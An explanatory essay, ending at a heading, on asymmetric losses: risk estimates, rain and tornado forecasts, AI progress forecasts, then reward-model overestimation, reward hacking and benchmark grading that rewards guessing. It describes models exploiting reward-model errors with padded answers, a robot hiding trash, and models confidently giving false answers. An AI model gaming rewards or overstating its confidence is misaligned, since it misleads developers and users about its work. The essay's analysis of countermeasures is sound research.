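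Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency built safety margins into nearly every step of its cancer risk estimates. The agency often assumed that plants ran at full capacity. To estimate the highest individual risk, it assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It used data from the most sensitive strain of animal. It also converted doses from mice to humans by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. Such margins multiply, so an analyst who sets each of five independent factors at twice its expected value gets 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

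### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that analysts overestimate some risks more than others, which can lead regulators to rank them incorrectly. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and analysts overestimate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators ban B and manufacturers switch to A, the ban increases the number of cancers.

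The exaggeration tends to be larger for less certain risks. If two chemicals have the same expected risk, but the standard deviation of the log risk is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, their 95th percentiles are 2.0 and 3.8 times the expected risk, so the less understood chemical looks almost twice as dangerous. By contrast, road deaths are well recorded, so the benefits of air bags can be exaggerated only slightly.

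In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline, and critics objected that this might increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had based its benzene estimate on workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times those in ordinary air. Its lead estimate counted only harms documented at or near current exposures, and its figure for heart disease deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. A direct comparison of the two estimates was therefore biased against the rule. The rule survived, partly because even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was below four cancer cases a year.

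Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using expected risk. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. People who consider cancer a worse death than others can give cancer deaths more weight in the decision without changing the probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser also warn that policy makers who know the risk figures are inflated may each discount them by a different amount.

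### The case for cautious defaults

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel warned the EPA against hastily lowering its estimates and wanted to preserve both good science and prudence. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety regulator also disputed the view popular in Congress that risk experts were overcautious.

Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that neither theory nor experiment shows how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and defenders of caution can start their argument there. To calculate an expected risk, scientists would have to judge the probability of each possible extrapolation formula. A fixed default at least prevents each side in a dispute from choosing the probabilities that suit it.

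An upper bound may also be less extreme than it sounds. When a risk is very uncertain, the expected risk can exceed an upper-bound estimate, because a few terrible possibilities can dominate the average. This is an exception to Nichols and Zeckhauser's claim that expected risks will be lower than upper-bound estimates. If the 35,000-fold range for the dry-cleaning fluid ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a log-normal distribution, the 95th percentile would be only 1.2 times the expected risk. With a slightly wider range, it would be lower than the expected risk. This is a reason to accept a single upper bound on the final estimate, but it doesn't justify compounding several upper bounds.

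*Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* argues that overreacting to small, ambiguous risks can divert resources from larger, known ones. A cautious default is therefore easiest to defend when regulators present it as a policy choice, apply it once to the final estimate, and treat likely substitutes with the same caution.

### Rain forecasts

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts with hourly records from nearby weather stations. They recorded the forecasts for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Each forecast gave the chance of precipitation during the day, from the same day to nine days ahead.

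The average same-day forecast was 23.2%, but rain fell only 18.0% of the time. The gap of 5.2 percentage points widened to 8.6 in the warm half of the year. The largest errors were in forecasts of a low chance of rain. The channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

The channel may have overstated the chance of rain because viewers resent getting wet unexpectedly more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a scientist at the channel told him it would probably be in trouble if its forecasts had no bias towards rain. That is evidence of a motive, but Bickel and Kim suggest another cause. The channel's forecasters did not edit the percentages directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and a program adjusted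 the numbers to match. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it may have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. The forecasts for eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, were also 5.2 percentage points too high on average, so the channel's computer models could produce such a bias even if forecasters were not being cautious.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, collected at 734 stations between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's average error over one to nine days was about −1 point. For one day ahead it was about +2 points, compared with +3.4 in the earlier study. The researchers left out same-day forecasts, where the bias had been largest, so they couldn't tell whether it had disappeared there too. Forecasts from the National Weather Service,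 the US government forecaster, were 3 to 5 points too low. This may be partly because the researchers counted a missing percentage as zero, and the service generally didn't display chances of 10%.

A forecast biased towards rain can harm even people who hate getting wet. Suppose getting soaked is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, so it makes sense to take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the forecast is 20% but the true chance is 5.5%, always taking the umbrella over 100 days does about 95 units of harm, counting each needless carry as one unit, while never taking it does about 50. The error hurts anyone whose threshold lies between 5.5% and 20%, but someone with a threshold of 1% would take the umbrella anyway.

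### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. The danger of missing a deadly tornado may justify this, but frequent false alarms could also teach people to ignore warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with a regression of casualties from 1986 to 2004 on the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that prove false), which varies across the country. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

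Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found a similar association for 1998 to 2017 after controlling for population, the tornado's energy and the share of people in mobile homes. Their estimates imply that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher is associated with about 6% more casualties (95% interval roughly 3% to 9%). A warning for the tornado itself is associated with 55% fewer casualties.

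Together, these figures show roughly when extra warnings would reduce casualties. Suppose forecasters warn of 70% of tornadoes, 70% of their warnings are false, and lowering the warning threshold would raise the false-alarm ratio to 80%. If the estimates reflect cause and effect and all tornadoes are equally dangerous, the lower threshold will reduce casualties only if it raises the share of tornadoes with a warning above about 76%. For every 100 tornadoes, forecasters would have to warn of at least six more to make up for about 140 more false alarms.

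But the estimates may not reflect cause and effect, because places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the regressions don't account for. The two studies also share seven years of data, so they are not independent confirmations.

Surveys have tried to measure directly how false alarms affect people's response to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe storms. Where the county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that people had taken some protective action were about 18% lower. Yet most respondents thought that false alarms were rare in their area, and their impressions predicted neither the actual ratio nor their own behavior. It is hard to see how unnoticed false alarms could have led people to ignore warnings, and Trainor and colleagues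 urge caution in interpreting the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

The evidence doesn't establish that false alarms lead to deaths, but it gives enough reason to doubt that extra warnings are harmless. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning and were missing more tornadoes as a result. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms because this can reduce scepticism. A warning service can tell people in advance that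 most warnings will prove false and why it issues them anyway, just as a flood forecast should state which quantile it reports.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI capability have missed in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to forecast AI results. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reported the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

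| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years, overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

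A scenario describes one possible path, however, which may differ from its author's median forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 2028 as his own median, a year later than the scenario's date. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the difference between the scenario and his median. The sign of an error can also mislead when the forecast is a date, because a date that is too early is a negative error but an overestimate of progress.

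Reputation could act as an asymmetric loss. An academic who predicts a breakthrough that never comes may look gullible, while one who misses a breakthrough has usually made the same mistake as many others. That would push forecasts of progress down. Other incentives could push them up. A company raising money may gain from bold predictions, and someone who fears that governments will be unprepared may prefer to give an early date. But as with evolved biases, people can tell such stories about errors in either direction, so the stories are weak evidence of an asymmetric loss.

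A run of errors on one side is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If the four results in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply only about a 3-in-100,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on the same advances in language models. If they depended entirely on one shared trend, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest probability in their column. For the specialists, the corresponding figures are 0.2% and 8.6%. More benchmarks wouldn't help much, because twenty results with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 contain about as much information on average bias as 1.2 independent ones.

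Forecasts of AI progress could also all be too low because forecasters adjust slowly to a new trend, which is one possible cause of the Federal Reserve's inflation errors. If a new training method speeds up progress on every test, forecasters who extrapolate the old rate will underestimate progress on all of them.

Forecasts on unrelated trends are more informative. Participants in the same tournament overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be and how much carbon would be captured from the air by 2024. A general fear of sounding too excited about technology would have made them underestimate progress in those areas too, though they may still have had such a fear about AI specifically.

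An experiment could test for a reputational loss without waiting for any outcomes. Researchers would randomly assign some forecasters to publish under their own names and others to answer anonymously, with payment based on a proper scoring rule. If the named forecasters consistently predicted slower progress, reputation would be a likely cause. Asking each person for both a full distribution and a single "best" date would help reveal a deliberate margin. If someone's distribution has a median of 2034 but they give a government the date 2029, they may be reporting an early quantile because a surprise would be harmful. To confirm that, researchers could ask for the date again after describing a decision in which preparing too early is the worse mistake. A forecaster who is allowing for the consequences of errors should move the date later and leave the distribution unchanged.

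## Training reward models and value estimates

A reward model predicts how good an output or action is, and a value estimate predicts the total future reward that follows from a state or action. Systems are often trained to optimize these predictions. Unlike a person reading a flood forecast, a system that optimizes a prediction searches for the cases where the prediction is highest, and those tend to be cases where it is too high.

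Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when the language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers.

Overestimates usually do more harm than underestimates here, because the language model may learn to give a bad answer every time if the reward model scores it too high. If the reward model scores a good answer too low, the language model loses only the difference in quality between that answer and the next best one.

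### Overestimation by selection

Suppose a system scores ten answers that all have a true value of 0. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are unbiased, but the highest of the ten scores is about 1.54 on average. With 100 answers the average highest score rises to about 2.51, and with 1,000 it rises to about 3.24.

An asymmetric loss would shift the scores of all the answers, including those the system doesn't pick. Selection leaves the average of the ten scores at 0 but makes the winner's score too high on average. A developer can tell the two effects apart by scoring randomly chosen answers as well as winners, or by rescoring the winner with a second model whose errors are independent. If selection is the only cause, the winner's second score averages 0.

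Picking the answer with the highest score can still work well. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten answers has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. Its score is too high by 1.09 on average, but it is still much better than a random answer.

Selecting answers by their reward-model scores becomes harmful when the model greatly overrates a few bad ones. Suppose the model scores ordinary answers exactly right, and their values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But one answer in 100 contains impressive padding that raises its score to 5, although its true value is −1.

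| Answers sampled | Chance that a padded answer wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.28 |
| 512 | 99% | −0.98 |

Best-of-N sampling means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) also found that a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers.

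Adding random noise to the scores before picking the highest limits how much the reward model overestimates the chosen answer. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) do this in *Privacy Without Regret* to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but the noise also makes the system less likely to pick an answer for its score alone. If the reward errors are normally distributed, the average overestimate of the chosen answer would keep growing as the system samples more answers, but the noise makes it level off at the variance of the errors divided by the scale of the noise.

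Errors can also spread from one value estimate to another. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions, updates each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the estimate for that next action is too high, the current one becomes too high as well. Suppose every state offers ten actions, all rewards are 0, and the system multiplies future value by 0.9 at each step. If every estimate keeps a fresh, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten errors averages about 1.54. The bias *b* then settles where *b* = 0.9 × (*b* + 1.54), which makes the estimates nearly 14 units too high. In practice, averaging over many updates reduces the noise and therefore the bias.

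### Which biases change the choice

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which answer wins. Preference data can't even reveal such a constant, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. Under the usual model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))),

where *r*A and *r*B are the rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single score from such a model is too high. What matters is whether it is too high relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

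Subtracting a margin that grows with uncertainty can change which answer ranks highest. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting half a standard deviation from each gives 0.9 and 0.7, so the first answer now ranks higher.

Whether the new order is better depends on what the estimates mean. If answers like the second really are worth 1.2 on average, choosing the second gives the higher expected reward, so the penalty is justified only if a bad result does more harm than an equally good result does good.

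But raw scores often aren't adjusted for luck. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the stated standard deviations are those of the scores' errors. The expected true value is then 0.96 for the answer that scored 1.0 and 0.6 for the one that scored 1.2. Ranking the answers by expected true value therefore reverses their order, even with a symmetric loss.

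Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behavior earns the most when the system can choose how long to continue. Suppose a robot can finish a job in 5 steps for a total reward of 10 or wander around for 20 steps for a total of 2. Adding 1 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 15 and 22, so the robot wanders. Subtracting 1 per step can make it give up too soon. A job that takes 5 steps and earns 3 in total would then be worth −2, which is less than the 0 it would get by stopping at once.

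The same applies to abstaining. If an assistant passes a question to a person whenever its best answer scores below 0, adding 0.5 to every score makes it give answers that should score −0.3. Such a cutoff is hard to use with preference-trained models, because their scores include an unknown constant that may differ from one question to the next.

### Older corrections for value estimates

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates. For each update, it picks the best next action according to one set and takes that action's value from the other. If an action was picked because the first set overestimated its value, there is no reason to expect the second set to overestimate it too.

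TD3, a 2018 method for continuous actions such as the movements of a robot's joints, also trains two value estimates. It chooses an action using a policy trained on one of them, then takes the lower of the two estimates as that action's value. The table shows the average signed error of each method's estimate of the best action's value, in a simplified case where the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

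| Method | Ten actions, all worth 0 | Two actions, worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +1.54 | +0.20 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | −0.24 |
| Lower of two estimates (TD3) | −0.05 | −0.58 |

Double Q-learning is unbiased when all the actions are equally good. Otherwise it tends to underestimate the best value, because it sometimes selects a worse action and uses that action's value. Taking the lower of the two estimates lowers the result further. Both corrections depend on the two estimates having different errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, double Q-learning's estimate for the ten equal actions is about 0.77 too high.

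Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, is for systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't try anything new. An overestimate for an action that rarely appears in the records can then survive indefinitely. To prevent this, the method adds a term to the training loss that lowers high estimates and raises the estimates of recorded actions. For each action, the result is

estimate = target − *w* × (*s*/*d* − 1),

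where *w* is the weight of the added term, *d* is the action's share of the data, and *s* is its share if the system chose actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimates.

Suppose two actions are both worth 1, one makes up 90% of the data and the other 10%, and *w* is 0.1. The estimates settle at about 1.03 for the common action and 0.69 for the rare one. This method slightly overestimates the common action here, although *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes it as uniformly pessimistic.

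Implicit Q-learning, from 2021, deliberately pushes some estimates upward. It learns from fixed records without estimating the value of unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of a state as a high expectile of the values of the actions recorded there, using a squared loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If those values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the 0.9 expectile is 0.86, which is above the average action's value but below 1.54, the average value of the best of ten actions.

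This upward push could overvalue actions whose rewards depend on luck. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. A high expectile of its rewards would be well above its true value of 1. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by learning each action's value with ordinary squared error, which averages over its random outcomes, and applying the expectile only across actions.

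*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an asymmetric loss to train a model that predicts the total reward that will follow an action. The training data mix good and bad attempts at a task, so the loss gives more weight to errors in one direction. A coefficient of 0.5 weights both directions equally.

### Turning uncertainty into a penalty

A common way to make a language model's rewards more cautious is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. The developer can use their average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty based on the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula:

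cautious reward = −β × log E[exp(−*R*/β)],

where *R* is the uncertain reward. They set β to the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, which is based on a measure called KL divergence. When β is very large, the formula gives the average score, and when β is close to 0 it gives the lowest. If *R* is normally distributed, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

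This is also the best prediction under LINEX loss with *a* = −1/β, which penalizes overestimates exponentially. A model trained with that loss would therefore learn to predict the cautious reward if it could observe true rewards.

The variance rule can give badly wrong results when the scores aren't approximately normally distributed. For example, eight of ten reward models might give an answer a score of 1 while the other two give it −1.

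| β | Full formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At the smallest β, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any of the ten models.

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the formula, which, for a normal distribution, adds the variance term instead of subtracting it. Uncertainty therefore justifies lower rewards only if the developer decides that overestimates are the worse error. The theory also doesn't determine the size of the penalty, because they use the same β for caution and for the KL penalty only for simplicity. Their main results are mathematical and don't include an experiment.

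The variance is also hard to estimate. With five reward models and normal errors, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 200 models. Searching for the highest penalized score makes the problem worse because it favors answers whose variance happens to be underestimated.

Adding models to the ensemble also reduces the error in the average score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the rewards from an ensemble of *n* models approaches the result of training on the ideal reward at a rate of 1/√*n*, so four times as many models would halve the remaining gap. But, as with forecasts, averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't correct it either, because the models' scores would be similar.

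Other recent methods use similar penalties. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gets its uncertainty estimates either from several reward models or by prompting a language model.

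### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues used a single reward model and penalized unusual answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers to school mathematics problems. The network's error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly when each method chose among 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model.

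| Method of choosing | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward after penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Most familiar answer, ignoring reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on school mathematics by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also report a relative gain of 15.5%, but this compares their method's best result at any number of answers with the ordinary method's result at 512 answers. When each method uses its best number of answers, the gain is 3.3 percentage points (82.6% against 79.3%).

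On the other two tests, ignoring the reward worked better than penalizing it. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those problems, and the penalty only partly corrected for this. Even on school mathematics, combining the reward with familiarity improved the result by less than one point over familiarity alone.

One example suggests why familiarity worked so well. Of 1,000 answers, the one with the highest reward was wordy and wrong, and it didn't give the final result in the required format. After the penalty, it fell to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. Unusual answers were often wrong in these tests, but a correct answer with an unusual layout would face the same penalty.

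The familiarity measure also worked better with simpler networks. The two largest networks reproduced the reward model's representations most accurately but led to final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for four simpler ones. Yu and colleagues explain that the more accurate networks could reproduce unusual answers too. Choosing the network with the lowest training loss would therefore have produced a worse detector.

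In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalize unusual answers while training the language model. They measure how unusual an answer is by how far its representation in the reward model lies from those of answers written before reinforcement learning began. They also flag an answer if a larger distance would occur less than 1% of the time under a normal distribution. If the normality assumption holds and training hasn't changed the answers, they should flag about 1% of them, so a much larger share is a reason to stop and look for reward hacking.

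### Lowering the scores that selection finds

A developer can also retrain the reward model on its own overestimates. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeated the following steps:

1. They sampled 64 answers to a prompt and picked the one with the highest reward.
2. They adjusted the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer.
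3. At the same time, they trained it to keep predicting human preferences correctly, so that it couldn't simply give every winner a low score.

They then trained small language models to summarize online posts. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
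| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model prevented a collapse when there was no KL penalty. But developers normally use that penalty, and the ordinary reward model with the penalty did almost as well as the pessimistic one without it. Combining the pessimistic model with the penalty gave a worse result than using either alone.

The pessimistic model's benefit for best-of-N sampling was also uncertain. It raised the preference rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. The ordinary model's results were still improving at 128 samples, so reward hacking had not yet outweighed the benefit of choosing among more answers.

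### Discounting rewards for agents

Singha applied a similar idea to agents that move through simple grid worlds or control simulated robots. The method reduces the influence of a reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators do. Singha compared it with nine other methods and reported up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The three annotators were simulated.

The method assumes that large reward errors come with large disagreements. This could fail in one of Singha's examples, a cleaning robot that hides trash instead of throwing it away. If every annotator sees a tidy room, they will all give the robot a high reward. Discounting can also shrink penalties. Multiplying an uncertain reward of −10 by 0.5 gives −5, which makes a possibly dangerous action look better.

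### Few direct tests of asymmetric losses

These methods make rewards more conservative, but they don't isolate the effect of an asymmetric training loss. No published experiment appears to compare two reward models for a language model that differ only in their training loss, one symmetric and the other penalizing overestimates more heavily. Part of the reason may be that preference data don't show whether any single reward is too high.

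The closest work to training a reward model for one-sided error is *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024). It fits 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, of each numerical rating of qualities such as helpfulness. The loss for the 5% quantile penalizes overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates, and the loss for the 95% quantile does the reverse. Together, the quantiles describe a distribution without favoring overestimates or underestimates.

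A formula applied afterwards added the caution by giving extra weight to low possible rewards. A language model trained with this formula scored better at the low end of the reward distribution than one trained on the average reward, and had a similar average score. But the same reward model produced these scores, so they don't show that people would have found fewer answers very bad. The distribution also reflects disagreement between ratings, not the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar answers.

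A direct test would train one reward model with a symmetric loss and another with an asymmetric loss on the same numerical ratings, then compare their errors on random answers and on the answers each model selects. It should include a third version that subtracts a constant from the symmetric model's scores. If the asymmetric loss lowers every score by about the same amount, the model trained with it will select the same answers as the third version and won't reduce reward hacking.

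### When caution costs more than it saves

A cautious system can reject good answers because they are unfamiliar, a criticism Yu and colleagues make of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Its method gives each answer a chance of selection proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. If four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, their chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% with one setting, and 12.5%, 21%, 29% and 37.5% with a setting three times as cautious. Spreading the chances protects against a top score that is badly wrong, but it often gives up the best answer when the top score is right.

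The summaries in Xu and colleagues' study show that unfamiliar answers can be good. The pessimistic reward model's best result came from a language model with a KL divergence of 114 from the original, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary model trained with the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty can exclude good behavior. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) suggests that the right amount of caution depends on how each prompt's scores are distributed near their maximum. Where high scores are rare, a few extreme ones can dominate the selection.

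Cautious reward estimates based on old data may also become less reliable as training continues. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the language model gradually moves towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. An uncertainty estimate fitted to the original answers then has to extrapolate to the new ones, so developers need fresh human judgments of the answers the model now tends to give.

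Underestimates can do more harm than overestimates when a system learns from the actions it tries. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1.0 and an unfamiliar one is worth 1.5, but the system estimates the unfamiliar one at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If it subtracts half a standard deviation from that estimate, it gets 0.7, so it never tries the unfamiliar action and loses 0.5 every time it chooses. If the unfamiliar action were worth only 0.5, a system that didn't subtract anything would try it, lose 0.5 and correct its estimate.

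For this reason, systems that explore often add a bonus for novelty. Yu and colleagues took their familiarity measure from such a method and reversed its sign. The bonus makes sense when mistakes do little harm and the system receives the true result. When it receives only the score from a fixed reward model, trying an overestimated answer doesn't reveal the error, and the high score makes the system more likely to give that answer again.

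## Grading language models without rewarding overconfidence or refusal

Many tests of language models check each answer against a known solution, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. But even a perfectly accurate check can encourage one-sided error, depending on how the test scores "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining earns 0. Guessing never scores lower than abstaining, so the model should answer however small that chance is. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining is better.

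The usual grading of language models is an asymmetric loss on the confidence that a model expresses by answering or abstaining. Answering counts as a confidence of 1 that the model's best answer is right, and abstaining counts as a confidence of 0. A wrong answer is therefore an overestimate, and "I don't know" is an underestimate if the best answer was right. The model misses a point it would have earned by answering when it underestimates, but loses nothing when it overestimates.

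More generally, if a wrong answer loses *k* points and the model is right with probability *q*, answering earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average. This is positive when *q* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the grader should therefore set the penalty at

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The grader can get the same thresholds without negative scores by giving *t* points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

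### How benchmarks may sustain false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading language models helps explain why they state plausible falsehoods. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a model trained to imitate a large body of text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but developers compare models on benchmarks where abstaining earns nothing. On those benchmarks, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model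 that admits its uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply different penalties to its figures.

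| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini guesses more and scores higher under the usual grading, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. The comparison doesn't show that grading made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

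Benchmark grades can change a model only if developers train on them or use them to decide which version to keep. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause false answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that new grading rules would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. The argument that grading encourages overconfidence is stronger for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the training reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

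Another objection is that a model may give a false birthday because it can't tell that it doesn't know the real one, which a penalty wouldn't fix. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many ways to hedge an answer.

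*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty in each question's instructions. Developers would then know the rule, and one model could in principle do best at every threshold. The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but it should be 3, since a 2-point penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. Some newer benchmarks already penalize wrong answers, including *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual knowledge in many fields.

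### Telling a model the penalty

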